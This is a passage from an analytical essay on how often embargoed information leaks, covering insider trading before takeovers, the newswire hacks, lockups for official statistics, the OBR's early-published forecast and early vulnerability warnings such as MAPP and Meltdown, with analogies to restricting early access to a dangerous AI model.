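Embargoes are broken more often in technology news, where these incentives are weaker. A journalist writing for Xconomy estimated from personal experience that 10 to 25% of embargoes in that field were broken, often with no punishment. That rate is at least ten times the rough limit for journals. In 2008 the website TechCrunch announced that it would break every embargo it agreed to. According to the Xconomy article, the practice spread because everyone who keeps an embargo loses out to whoever breaks it, so each break makes the next promise harder to trust.

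A reporter who breaks a journal embargo also usually gains little, because the journal responds by letting everyone else publish. In August 2016 the website Motherboard published a story about an embargoed study of how dogs hear human voices, then withdrew it and apologized. By then the journal had lifted the embargo and rivals were rushing out their own versions, so Motherboard's lead was short. Robert Lee Hotz of the Wall Street Journal complained that the break had left everyone with superficial rewrites of the press release.

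A reporter also gains only by publishing, usually under a byline, so the journal can see at once whom to punish. In the model's terms, p is close to 1. By contrast, someone who trades shares on an unpublished trial result, or uses a restricted AI model to break into a computer, doesn't put their name to it and gains most if nobody notices.

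## Insiders who trade quietly before company announcements

When one company plans to buy another, its directors, lawyers, bankers and public relations advisers may know weeks before the market does. The buyer usually offers more than the current share price, so the target's shares jump when the news comes out. Anyone who knows in advance can buy shares, wait for the jump and sell. This is insider trading, a crime in the US, the UK and the EU.

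Heavy buying tends to push a price up, and stock exchanges record every price. Researchers can therefore look for signs that people quietly used leaked information before any takeover in a period, including takeovers that never led to an accusation. This avoids much of the bias in lists of leaks taken from the news.

### Measuring a leak from prices

The usual method, an event study, compares a share's actual return with the return it would probably have had without the news. Researchers first take an ordinary period and estimate how the share moves with the market. Its expected return on day t is then

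E(R_t) = α + βM_t,

where M_t is the market's return that day, β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average drift. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises 1% and the share rises 4%, the expected return is 1.2% and the abnormal return is 2.8%.

One such day proves little, because shares jump for all kinds of reasons. Researchers therefore line up many companies by announcement date and average their abnormal returns, so that most of the unrelated jumps cancel out. Adding up the averages day by day gives the cumulative abnormal return. The run-up is the share of the total move that comes before the announcement:

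run-up = (cumulative abnormal return before the announcement) / (cumulative abnormal return once the market has absorbed the news).

Economists also use this approach to study trading just before central bank decisions.

In *Merger Announcements and Insider Trading Activity*, Keown and Pinkerton (1981) applied the market model to 194 US companies whose takeovers became public between 1975 and 1978. They estimated each company's α and β, which relate its stock returns to the market's, over 100 trading days ending about five weeks before the announcement. The cumulative abnormal return was zero 25 trading days before the announcement and then rose.

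| Trading day | Average abnormal return (%) | Cumulative abnormal return (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days before | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| 4 days before | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| 3 days before | 1.1 | 9.1 |
| 2 days before | 1.6 | 10.7 |
| 1 day before | 2.6 | 13.3 |
| Announcement | 12.0 | 25.3 |
| 1 day after | 1.4 | 26.7 |

About half of the rise in share prices, 13.3 of 26.7 percentage points, came before the merger was announced. Trading volume rose too, and in the last week before the announcement it averaged about three and a half times its level three months earlier. Directors and other insiders who had to report their trades weren't responsible. At 76% of the companies, they neither bought nor sold on the open market in the month before the announcement. Keown and Pinkerton concluded that people with inside information were trading through friends and relatives, and called merger announcements "poorly held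 secrets".

### Run-up without a leak

The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the sample contains only companies that were taken over. Suppose a bid would lift a share from 100 to 130, and investors initially see a 5% chance of one, so the share trades at 101.5. Then a competitor merges, investors reasonably raise the chance to 20%, and the price rises to 106. If a bid follows, an event study records 4.5 points of the 28.5-point rise as run-up, or 16%, although nobody leaked anything. If no bid follows, the price falls back and the company never enters the sample.

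A bidder may also lawfully buy some of the target's shares before announcing an offer, which raises the price. Keown and Pinkerton could not separate these purchases from insider trading. They compared shares listed on an exchange, where regulation might deter insiders, with shares traded privately between dealers. The run-up was 43% for the listed shares and 56% for the others, but the daily returns did not differ significantly.

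Prosecutions give more direct evidence. *Informed Options Trading prior to Takeover Announcements* (Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam, 2017) describes a 1992 study by Meulbroek of illegal trades that US regulators had already identified. The study found that half of the rise in share price before the announcement came on days when the insiders traded. Insiders can therefore account for much of the rise in takeovers where someone was caught, though those takeovers are probably not typical.

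Augustin and his co-authors looked at options instead of shares. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is well above the current one, the option is cheap and pays off only if the share price jumps soon, which suits someone who knows a bid is coming. They tested each of 1,859 US takeovers between 1996 and 2012 and found unusually heavy option trading in the 30 days before the announcement in 467 of them, or 25%. The test has a 5% false alarm rate, so chance alone would produce about 93.

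Augustin and colleagues then looked for innocent explanations. A database covering newspapers and more than 19,000 other sites had news or rumours about only 40 of the 467 deals. Company insiders had reported no option trades in those 30 days. In only 17 deals had an active investor disclosed a stake of more than 5% in the target, though this check would miss a bidder who stopped at 4%. Option volume tended to rise before share volume, so the traders probably weren't just following the stock market. Similar companies that received no bid showed no comparable rise. After removing every deal with a possible public explanation, including any with odd trading in the shares, the researchers had 236 left, or 13% of all the takeovers.

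Some of the 236 may not involve a crime. Augustin said in IR Impact's *Shining a light on insider trading during M&A* (2014) that some of the buyers may have been well-informed traders making educated guesses. The options traded in court cases were also cheap and short-dated, but a confident speculator would choose the same kind.

The test also misses many suspected cases of insider trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law against insider trading, brought cases over about 8% of the takeovers, or roughly 150. Only 43 of those takeovers were among the 467 with unusual option volume. Some of the accused had traded shares instead, and others may have bought too few options to stand out. The 13% could be too high or too low.

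### The UK's market cleanliness statistic

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's market regulator, publishes the percentage of takeovers in which the target's share price rose unusually just before the announcement. For 2025 the figure was 41.1%, according to the FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26*, and the five-year average was 33.7%.

*A revision of our market cleanliness statistic methodology* (Rahimi, Hainsworth and colleagues, 2024) explains how the regulator calculates its market cleanliness statistic. The regulator takes the takeover target's abnormal return over the 48 hours ending five minutes before the announcement and ranks it against the share's other 48-hour returns over a 60-day baseline. It does the same for 500 other UK shares over the same hours. If the target's rank is in the top tenth of all the ranks, the takeover counts as having an abnormal price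 move. Comparing the target with other shares helps distinguish a leak from a jump in the whole market.

About a tenth of shares would pass this test at any time, leak or no leak. If that also holds for takeover targets, and the test catches every rise connected with a coming bid, the true share x satisfies

0.411 = x + 0.1(1 − x),

which gives about 35%. The statistic is also noisy. There were only about 75 takeover announcements a year between 2020 and 2023, and with a sample that small the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The increase from 38% in 2024 could easily be chance. The FCA partly blamed volatile markets, as MoneyAM reported, although the new method is designed to allow for them.

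These figures also aren't comparable with the much lower ones from before the method changed, such as 8% for 2021. The old method ignored trading on the day of the announcement, and in 2023 more than a third of announcements came while the market was open.

Press reports could explain many of the share price rises before announcements. The media had already reported 42 of the 110 takeovers announced in London between April 2024 and May 2025, according to City AM's *FCA ‘concerned’ over number of takeovers leaked to press*. Those reports may also have come from leaks, but they are early publication rather than insider trading, and anyone who bought shares after reading them was not an insider.

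Price moves can also bring an announcement forward. In *FCA finds evidence of unusual trading ahead of 38% of takeover announcements*, the law firm White & Case found that press speculation or share price movements had forced 40% of the announcements that opened UK takeovers in 2024. If a share price happens to jump during secret talks and the company has to respond, the jump will appear just before the announcement even if nobody leaked.

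The FCA has two other measures, which cover all kinds of price-sensitive announcements. The first tracks abnormal rises in trading volume, which occurred before 154 of 1,898 announcements in 2025, or 8.1%. The second tracks trading by accounts that don't normally trade a share but suddenly trade it heavily in the right direction and make a large profit. These accounts made 5.5% of the trades in the sensitive periods before announcements in 2025, up from 4% the year before, according to the FCA's *OE-M08*. The second measure comes closer to identifying individual insiders, but it would miss someone who trades the share regularly or in small amounts.

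### The newswire thefts

Researchers know which announcements leaked in one large case. Companies send their earnings reports to a newswire, a firm that distributes press releases, several hours before publication. From 2010 to 2015, a group of Russian and Ukrainian hackers broke into the three largest newswires, copied the unpublished releases and sold them to traders, some of whom gave the hackers lists of companies whose releases they wanted. The traders usually had one afternoon to trade on the information. On 17 October 2013, they bought Align Technology shares at about $45, and the next day the stock closed at $57.98. They made more than $100 million in total.

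The hackers had access to Marketwired from 2010 to the end of 2013, to PR Newswire on and off until 2012, and to Business Wire for half of 2015. *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2019) used these changes in access as a natural experiment. Unlike the takeover studies, it compared earnings reports that passed through a newswire while the hackers had access with reports they could not reach. Rumour and lawful analysis should affect both groups about equally, so the difference between them measures the effect of the theft.

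The authors' updated figures, in *Price Revelation from Insider Trades* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2026), cover 43,687 announcements. They estimated

overnight return = b × surprise + c × (surprise if exposed),

where the surprise is the gap between actual and forecast earnings, divided by the share price. In the simplest version, b was 1.364 and c was −0.212. For the same surprise, then, the overnight price move was about 15% smaller if the hackers had access, because some of the news was already in the price. For announcements that the SEC named in its cases, the reduction was as much as 50%. The extra price movement before publication came in the afternoon, after most companies had uploaded their reports. There was none in the morning, when the hackers had little to steal.

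The hackers and traders in this scheme could read the full text of any release on a newswire they had broken into, yet the price response changed by only 15% on average. They chose which reports to trade on, and Akey and colleagues could identify just 724 of these from court records. A small price run-up before an announcement, or none, is therefore poor evidence that the news stayed secret. The scheme lasted more than five years. It ended after police in Mexico arrested one of the hackers and the SEC used new software to trace suspicious trades to accounts whose owners had family or social ties.

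One break-in at a newswire exposed the earnings of hundreds of companies at once, even if the companies themselves had kept them secret. This kind of common cause failure also matters for AI developers and their suppliers.

### Trading before drug-trial results

Doctors who run a drug trial may learn the result before investors do, and the result can decide whether a small company survives. In December 2024 the SEC charged Sai-Hong Ignatius Ou, an oncologist who was testing a cancer drug for Nuvalent, with buying the company's shares after he learned of good results. The shares rose 60% when Nuvalent announced them, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

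Statistical studies disagree about how common this is. *Biotechnology stock prices before public announcements* (2000) looked at 98 products in late-stage trials and 49 under review by advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration, and found indirect evidence that insider trading was common. In another study, reported by Science & Enterprise, share prices rose by an average of 13.7% in the 120 days before good trial results and fell by 0.7% before bad ones. Insider trading may not explain this difference, because over four months a company with a promising drug may publish other good news, and analysts may correctly guess which trials will succeed.

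The same researchers found no significant gap before the FDA's decisions. The agency may keep secrets better than the trial investigators, or investors may have already worked out the likely decision from the published results.

The largest study, *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes* (Singh, Rocafort and colleagues, 2022), examined 13,807 trials and found no sign of insider trading in share prices, which showed no significant abnormal return on the day before the news. But it tested only that day, and most of the trials hardly affected the share price. When a trial met its main goals, the sponsor's shares rose by 0.46% on average. The study could easily have missed insiders who bought a few weeks early or traded only on the trials that mattered most. *Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results of Investigational Compounds* also found no detectable insider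 trading, but it looked at large drug companies, where one trial seldom moves the price much. It noted that US regulators had charged or sued nearly 100 people since 2007 over inside information about drugs and medical devices.

The FDA gives outside advisers confidential reports on a drug about a month before they meet to discuss it, which is the closest thing here to an access embargo. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Informed Options Trading Before FDA Approves Drugs May Be Growing Problem* (2022) describes a study of options trading around the undisclosed dates of those reports. The researchers warned that informed trading may start months before the FDA decides, earlier than anyone had thought to look for it.

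### Insider lists

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept in its own law after Brexit, requires a company to list everyone working for it who has access to inside information. Its banks, lawyers and other advisers must also keep lists. Each entry gives the person's identity, the reason for their access, and the date and time they got it. The company must take reasonable steps to have people on the list acknowledge in writing their duties and the penalties. It must also update the list promptly and give it to the regulator on request.

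People on an insider list can't plead ignorance, and investigators can compare the names with brokerage records, but the list doesn't prevent anyone from trading. The law sets no limit on its length, and the list works only if it is complete. Euronext describes a French case in which a company's head of consolidation, who helped prepare its accounts, saw draft results and made €342,344 by trading on them twice. Neither that person nor the newswire hackers were on an insider list.

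A deal should be more likely to leak as more people learn of it. If each person is equally likely to leak, the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of people, though Keown and Pinkerton quote J. William Robinson, whose firm solicited shareholders' votes in takeover battles, as saying that it grows "geometrically" with each new person. Robinson also pointed out that the circle widens quickly as a deal gets close, which fits the daily figures, where most of the run-up comes in the last week. This timing doesn't prove that the wider circle is the cause, because someone who has known for a month may also prefer to buy late.

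No published study seems to have compared the length of insider lists with leakage. The nearest evidence is from Acharya and Johnson (2010), who studied buyouts by private equity firms between 2000 and 2006. Suspicious trading in shares and options was more common when more investors put up equity, while suspicious trading in bonds and in contracts that insure against default was more common when more lenders took part. This would be hard to explain by deal size alone, because a big deal should attract attention in all of these markets. Their earlier paper, *Insider Trading in Credit Derivatives*, found that signs of leakage in default insurance increased with the number of banks that had lent to a company. Both studies count organisations, and neither gives a leak rate that could be used elsewhere.

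Market soundings are a less worrying case. Before a large sale of shares, a bank may confidentially ask selected investors whether they would buy, and those investors must not trade until the news is public. The FCA's *Market soundings in UK equity capital markets* (2026) reviewed 63 transactions. Banks told an average of 33 investors per deal, and nearly 90 in one case, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on market soundings in UK equity capital markets* (2026). Trading volume fell by 13% during the soundings, but the FCA found no material effect on share prices, the law firm HSF Kramer reports. A few of the deals could still have leaked without noticeably changing the average, and the FCA warned banks that the risk rises with the number of investors and the length of the sounding. Even so, a few dozen professional investors can apparently keep information confidential fairly well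 when they expect to be included in future soundings.

### What criminal penalties deter

The condition that keeps reporters waiting, G < pL, applies to insiders too. The loss from punishment, L, can include prison, but the chance of punishment, p, is low. Augustin and his co-authors could not explain the option trading in 236 takeovers, and the SEC brought cases over 24 of them. If insiders were behind all 236, p was about 0.1, and the loss from punishment had to be more than about ten times the profit to deter them. The chance was higher if some of the trading was innocent, and lower if many insiders traded without leaving a visible trace.

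Enforcement seems to help. The UK statistic, calculated by its old method, fell from about 30% in 2009 to 15% in 2013, and FCA researchers thought tougher regulation after the financial crisis might be the reason. But criminal penalties have not brought insider trading close to zero, even in markets where regulators can search every trade.

They also work only on people the courts can reach. US authorities charged more than 20 people over the newswire thefts, and those outside Ukraine pleaded guilty or were convicted. By 2019 the suspects living in Ukraine had not been extradited, so for them L was close to zero.

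## Sealed rooms and early-access lists for official statistics

Employment figures and central bank decisions can move the whole market within seconds, so anyone who sees them early can profit much as an insider does before a takeover. Governments have still given some people early access. Some agencies shut reporters in a room until the release, while others sent the figures to a list of trusted officials, so we can compare how the two controls worked on similar information.

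### How a lockup works

A lockup is an embargo whose recipients can't communicate with anyone outside until it ends. The US Department of Labor, which publishes the monthly employment figures, used lockups so that reporters would have time to write accurate stories. The department's *Policy Statement and News Organization Agreement* (2012) required news organisations to apply for a place and sign an agreement. One of the two lockup rooms was for television.

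A lockup usually began 30 minutes before the release. Under the 2012 rules, reporters left their phones, bags, coats, calculators and pens outside, and the department gave them paper and pens, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Staff monitored the room with equipment that detects signals. Reporters received the figures, put questions to officials and wrote their stories on computers with no internet connection. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the department's employment figures, the connections came back at the exact moment of release and the stories went out.

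Many of these precautions were new in 2012. The *CleanSweep RedTeam report* (2011), a security review of the lockup, records that regulators had approached the U.S. Department of Labor over the previous four years because they feared that key figures were getting out early. The department also shut out Need to Know News, a small news agency suspected of leaking. After Bloomberg and others complained about the department's first plan for tighter rules, its *Update to the April 10, 2012, Policy Statement on DOL Lock-Ups* (2012) let news organisations keep using their own computers, with extra security. The department later decided that reporters should write on paper.

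### Trading before Federal Reserve decisions

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also gave reporters its interest rate decisions half an hour early. In *Can information be locked up*, Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016) found signs of trading on those decisions during the embargo, but no such signs during the lockups for payrolls (the number of people in work), producer prices or gross domestic product (GDP).

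Bernile and colleagues studied a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It trades almost around the clock, so it was open at 8:30 in the morning, when the payroll and GDP figures come out and the stock market is still closed. Their May 2014 draft uses data from September 1997 to June 2013, including 127 Federal Reserve announcements. Early knowledge is worth little if the market has already guessed the decision, so they worked out the expected interest rate from another futures market and looked for decisions that differed from it by more than an eighth of a percentage point. They also counted unusually large reactions to the Federal Reserve's bond-buying announcements after 2008, which brought the total to 25 surprises.

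For each period they calculated the order imbalance,

(B − S) / (B + S),

where B is the volume of trades that buyers started and S the volume that sellers started. If buyers start 545 of 1,000 equal trades and sellers start 455, the imbalance is 9%. In this market it is normally under 1%. During the half-hour embargo before a surprise, it was 8.4 to 9.5 percentage points higher, in the direction that would turn out to be profitable, than before an announcement the market had expected. The price also moved about 0.2% further in that direction. Most of the unusual orders came between 20 and 10 minutes before the release, and the price moved in the last ten minutes. In the half hour before the embargo began, the researchers found nothing unusual.

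Estimates of the profits are much rougher. Ang (2017), in *Can Information Be Locked Up*, a digest of the published study, estimates $4.5 million to $210.5 million across all the surprises and markets examined. With about 25 surprises, that is $180,000 to $8.4 million per surprise.

The result comes from a small number of afternoons. The suspicious trading also came mainly before good news, such as unexpectedly large rate cuts. Bernile and colleagues suggest that limits on betting against shares may have deterred traders who knew of bad news, but the evidence of a leak would be more convincing if the trading had appeared as strongly before bad news.

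The finding of no trading ahead of the other figures is better supported. The draft covered 189 releases of each kind, and a quarter to a third were surprises, so there were more chances to detect a leak than with the Federal Reserve. The researchers had to judge surprises against surveys of economists, which go out of date. But prices jumped after the surprising figures came out, so advance knowledge would have been valuable.

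### Whether the room made the difference

The Federal Reserve gave news organisations embargoed information either in a lockup room or through an application they could use elsewhere, according to a 2016 audit by its inspector general, *The Board Should Strengthen Controls to Safeguard Embargoed Sensitive Economic Information*. A reporter using the application at an ordinary desk could phone someone before the embargo lifted. If rate decisions were sent that way, this would be an obvious weakness, and the Labor Department's room would seem more secure.

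The dates don't fit this explanation very well. The Labor Department tightened its rules in 2012 and the data end in mid-2013, so for most of the 16 years the department ran the looser lockup that had worried regulators. Need to Know News had press credentials from 2006. Bernile and colleagues checked whether the results changed around that year and found that they did not. The department's payroll figures therefore show no sign of a leak even when its security was poor. Either nobody exploited the weaknesses on a large scale, or those who did traded in ways this test would miss.

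Bernile and colleagues point out that the leak may have come from Federal Reserve insiders, who could have timed their trades to look like a press leak. A later audit by the Federal Reserve OIG (2023) found that hundreds of people with access to the most confidential rate-setting information weren't subject to the extra trading rules that applied to senior officials. In July 2026 the inspector general cited recent incidents in which insiders had compromised such information, as the law firm Orrick (2026) reports. Those incidents came long after the trades in the study, but they show that even a perfectly sealed press room would not prevent leaks by insiders.

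Good forecasting could also explain why prices drift the right way before an announcement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases* (2016) describes research in which a predictor built only from public information could plausibly account for the drift. A skilled forecaster has no obvious reason to wait for the embargo to begin, which counts in favour of a leak. But *Price Drift Before US Macroeconomic News* (2017) also found that prices start to move about 30 minutes before US economic news, and attributed this to some combination of leaks and superior forecasting. Traders may prefer to buy shortly before a release, so the half-hour timing is weaker evidence of a leak than it seems.

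The Federal Reserve tightened its procedures in steps. Reuters' *Fed Should Better Safeguard Economic Data, Internal Watchdog Says* reported that a news organisation accidentally published details of the rate-setting committee's minutes early in 2015, after which the central bank changed how it released them. According to American Banker's *Fed Watchdog Urges Central Bank to Safeguard Embargoed Releases*, the inspector general found problems serious enough to send an urgent memo that July, before finishing the full audit. The audit recommended that officials follow their existing controls more strictly and add new ones. *Fed must strengthen policies with media* (Roush, 2016) relates that the audit also warned that some news organisations were using their early access to advertise high-speed data feeds to automated traders. Selling speed is legal, but it gives recipients a reason to want the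 information that has little to do with informing the public.

### Ending early access in the UK

In the UK, ministers and officials on approved lists used to receive many official statistics up to 24 hours before publication. They had their phones and colleagues around them instead of being locked in a room, so secrecy depended on each of them keeping quiet. The Office for National Statistics ended this access for its own figures in July 2017.

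That allows a before-and-after test, which Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe carried out in *Drift Begone!* While officials still had early access, prices tended to drift in the right direction before UK figures came out, and the drift weakened after that access ended. This is in some ways better evidence than the American comparison, because the same office published the same kinds of figures before and after, and the main change was who saw them first. Forecasting alone doesn't easily explain the weaker drift, since good forecasters could still forecast in August 2017.

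Markets in 2017 differed from those of earlier years in other ways, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule all of them out as explanations. It also can't identify who leaked, because removing everyone from the lists would have stopped leaks whether they came from a few careless people or from many.

The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, had already given up a similar practice. In 2013 the Evening Standard mistakenly released an embargoed briefing on the Budget, the government's main annual statement on tax and spending. A review that year ended substantive embargoed releases, according to HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026).

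### The forecast with a guessable address

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the UK's official economic forecasts, had a simpler embargo. It published each forecast on its website as soon as the chancellor (the finance minister) finished the Budget speech. On 26 November 2025, the forecast was available almost an hour before the speech began.

The OBR announced the results of its *Investigation into November 2025 EFO publication error* (2025) five days later. The forecast's web address followed the same pattern as earlier ones, so a reader could find it by changing the month and year in the previous autumn's address, as the BBC (2025) explained. The OBR assumed its website would refuse requests before the release time, which would have made a guessable address harmless, but the software that handled downloads let anyone with the address open the file directly. Outsiders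 later guessed the online location of Anthropic's Mythos Preview too.

At about 11:30, a web developer began uploading documents to what everyone involved thought was a private draft area. Someone downloaded the forecast at 11:35, and Reuters published the first figures from it at 11:41. The OBR learned of this two minutes later, when a journalist from another organisation contacted it. Staff then struggled to take the file down because so many people were trying to reach the site.

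The first investigation counted 43 downloads, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, using fuller records, found at least 24,701. Its *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026) explains that a separate company was storing copies of the file around the world to cope with demand, and the OBR had not had that company's logs. Those copies also made the mistake hard to undo. The developer renamed the original at 12:07 p.m., but people still occasionally received stored copies after 4 p.m.

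The fuller logs also recorded 534 failed requests for the file before it existed, starting the previous afternoon. Of these, 520 had the same unusual browser signature and mostly arrived every 60 to 90 seconds, so they almost certainly came from an automated program, which needed no password or inside source.

The March 2025 forecast had also been downloaded early. The first investigation found one early download, made while the chancellor was speaking, and the NCSC found 16. Reuters has acknowledged that it got in, and it sent out alerts based on the document. The Treasury found no evidence that anyone at the Treasury, the OBR or another news organisation had noticed, and the OBR therefore used the same faulty arrangement in November. The fault probably dated from January 2023 or earlier, but the logs were kept for only 12 months, so nobody can check whether forecasts before March 2025 were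 also accessed early. The OBR thinks this is less likely because its web addresses used to be harder to predict.

An international news agency published from an embargoed document, and the document's owner didn't find out for eight months. This complicates estimates of leak rates, because early publication is supposed to be the easy kind of leak to count.

The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December. The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) confirms that it has moved its market-sensitive publications to GOV.UK, the government's main website, which has scheduled release built in. The October 2026 forecast came out there. The Treasury and the OBR are also working with the Bank of England on a plan for the next leak. The aim will probably be to keep a few traders from having information that the rest of the market lacks. One way to do that is to publish the whole forecast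 at once, but a developer can hardly respond to the leak of a dangerous model by releasing it to everyone.

### Why a lockup cannot last for months

Shortening an embargo makes a leak less likely but doesn't prevent one. In the earlier example of 50 organisations with a leak rate of 1% a month, the chance of a leak over three months was 78%. At the same rate, the chance over half an hour is only about one in 2,900. Yet the Federal Reserve's embargo also lasted half an hour, and if the suspicious trades did come from a leak, the rate during that half hour was far higher than 1% a month. Traders gain most from a secret just before its release, when other news is least likely to interfere, so shortening an embargo first removes the time when people are least tempted to leak.

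A sealed room can stop reporters from sending messages only while they are inside, and it doesn't stop the officials who prepared the figures from leaking them. It works for reporters because they can read a few pages and write a story without talking to anyone outside, and nobody needs the story until the embargo ends.

Software defenders can't work in a sealed room, because repairing a flaw involves people outside it. They also have to go home at night, so they can't be kept there until the early-access window closes. If they can't share any findings outside the room before then, they gain very little from their head start.

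A government preparing a Budget is in a similar position. The OBR needs at least ten weeks' notice for a forecast, and departments pass drafts and estimates to each other during the work. The Treasury already kept lists of the people allowed to see its most sensitive plans. But on 13 November 2025, almost two weeks before the Budget, the Financial Times reported that the government had dropped a plan to raise income tax rates. Investigators interviewed more than sixty ministers, advisers and officials but did not find the source. They recommended a review of how many people had access, and the Treasury's most senior official, James Bowler, told a House of Commons committee that the groups with access were probably too large.

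The Treasury is now cutting those groups, blocking email attachments for the most sensitive material, limiting printing and downloading, and recording who opens what. It accepts that this will make some work between departments harder, and that there will always be some risk of a deliberate leak.

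## Advance warnings of software flaws that reach attackers

Someone who finds a serious flaw in a widely used program can publish it at once, which tells attackers as well as users, or tell only the maker, who may then do nothing. Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise. The finder reports the flaw privately, and the maker confirms it and prepares a fix. Selected firms also get advance warning because they ship the same code or sell products that detect attacks. Everyone keeps quiet until an agreed date, when the fix and a description of the flaw come out.

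The usual limit is 90 days. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, did much to establish this limit by normally publishing flaws after 90 days whether or not the maker was ready.

Advance warning of software flaws is the closest older parallel to giving defenders a dangerous AI model first. In both cases, the recipients have to do technical work with the secret, and attackers can use a leak to break into computers. But a software flaw is of little use to attackers once users have installed the fix, whereas a model that finds flaws can go on to find others.

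### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Microsoft fixes most flaws in its products on the second Tuesday of each month. Since 2008 the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has told security companies about them in advance, so their products can recognise attacks as soon as the flaws become public. MAPP has about 100 members (Red Hot Cyber, 2025). They sign a non-disclosure agreement and typically get the details two weeks early, according to *Microsoft reportedly cuts China's early access to bug disclosures, PoC exploit code* (2025).

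In one well-established leak, demonstration code for a Windows flaw appeared on a Chinese website in March 2012, days after Microsoft had released the fix. Luigi Auriemma, who discovered the flaw, recognised data from his own report in the code. According to Cyber Security News, Microsoft found that Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, a member of its advance-warning programme, had broken its agreement, and expelled it. Because the fix was already out, the leak mainly left users less time to install it.

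The evidence for a leak in 2021 is much weaker. Hackers broke into tens of thousands of Exchange email servers that year. The attacks increased sharply around 28 February, five days after Microsoft sent demonstration code to MAPP members and two days before it released the fixes. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the attackers' tools resembled that code and that Microsoft was investigating. But the attacks began in January, before members had received anything, and Microsoft announced no finding against any member. Moneyoval still counts the episode as one of three major MAPP breaches.

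The third case involves SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, in which a researcher demonstrated a flaw at a hacking contest in May 2025. Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to a Trend Micro manager cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. ProPublica reports that Microsoft found that Chinese hackers were exploiting SharePoint weaknesses as early as 7 July, a day before the company released a patch. The patch was incomplete, and attackers later broke into more than 400 systems, including some at the US Department of Energy.

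Those dates fit a leak but don't prove one. The attackers may have found the flaw themselves, and anyone could have learned about it from the faulty patch in time for the later waves. Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) that Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked, and that in July it cut back what it sends to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, which would include China. Those members now get a general written description without demonstration code (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*).

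The new rule doesn't depend on identifying who leaked a warning. A company legally required to report flaws might pass on a warning even if none of its staff wanted to betray Microsoft, and expelling offenders one at a time would not remove that requirement. But the rule also gives honest members in those countries less information for building their protections.

MAPP also allows a rough estimate of a leak rate. If it had 100 members throughout its first 17 years, and they held unpublished flaws about half the time, their exposure was roughly 10,000 organisation-months. One leak would then imply a rate of 0.01% per organisation per month, and three would imply 0.03%. Both are below 0.07%, the rate at which an embargo shared by 50 organisations would have a 0.9 chance of lasting three months. If nine leaks in ten went unnoticed, however, three known leaks would imply a rate of 0.3%, and the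 chance would fall to 0.64.

### Clues left by the repair work

On 1 June 2017 Project Zero told the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm about processor flaws later named Meltdown and Spectre. The flaws could let one program read another's secrets, and they affected most computers then in use. Fixing them required changes to operating systems and cloud services, so more people were told about them. The companies eventually settled on 9 January 2018 for publication, 222 days after the first report and far beyond Project Zero's usual limit.

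Linux developers do most of their work in public, so in late 2017 outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change to the way Linux separates programs from the core of the system. The change slowed computers down, which developers would normally resist, and some of the explanatory comments were missing. On 26 December an AMD engineer publicly proposed exempting his company's chips and gave a reason that hinted at the underlying problem. Cloud companies were also warning customers to expect restarts in early January. The Register put these clues together in a story on 2 January. The companies keeping the problem secret disclosed it the next day, six days ahead of schedule.

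To protect computers, the recipients had to change code and restart machines, and outsiders could see them doing it. An embargo can therefore fail because recipients use it as intended, even if none of them breaks a promise. The risk grows as defenders move from studying a flaw to repairing it.

Limiting advance warnings to a small group also puts other developers at a disadvantage. The developers of FreeBSD, a smaller operating system, heard about the flaws only in late December, and OpenBSD's developers got no advance warning. Both had to begin their repairs much later than the large companies.

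The organisations that package Linux for users share warnings on a private mailing list whose rules allow an embargo of at most 14 days, with less than seven preferred. An embargo as long as Meltdown's would not have been allowed. People who find flaws are supposed to wait until publication is near before using the list, so most of the work of preparing a fix has to happen elsewhere.

A predecessor of that list, vendor-sec, shut down in 2011 after its moderator discovered that an intruder could read its messages. A short limit on secrecy reduces what such an intruder could learn. If a list receives two reports a week, it holds about four unpublished flaws at a time under a 14-day limit and about 26 under a 90-day limit. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, also see little reason to delay releasing a finished fix. Their security policy normally allows a delay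 of up to seven days, and only for testing and coordinating a large rollout.

### Why set a deadline at all

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled how long a coordinator should keep a software flaw secret, given that secrecy is risky and publication can help attackers. In their model, the maker knows the deadline and chooses when to release a fix. The maker typically takes longer than would be best for society, because users bear much of the harm from attacks. A deadline gives the maker more reason to hurry, but if it's too short, attackers learn of the flaw before a fix exists.

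A simplified version shows why the best deadline lies in between. Suppose a fix that takes t days costs the maker 900/t, so faster fixes cost more. Until the fix arrives, users lose 1 unit a day while the flaw is secret and 4 a day once it is public. The maker bears only a ninth of these losses. With no deadline, it minimises 900/t + t/9 by taking 90 days. If the flaw is already public, it minimises 900/t + 4t/9 by taking 45 days.

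| Flaw becomes public on | Fix arrives on | Cost of the fix | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 45 | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Day 30 | Day 45 | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
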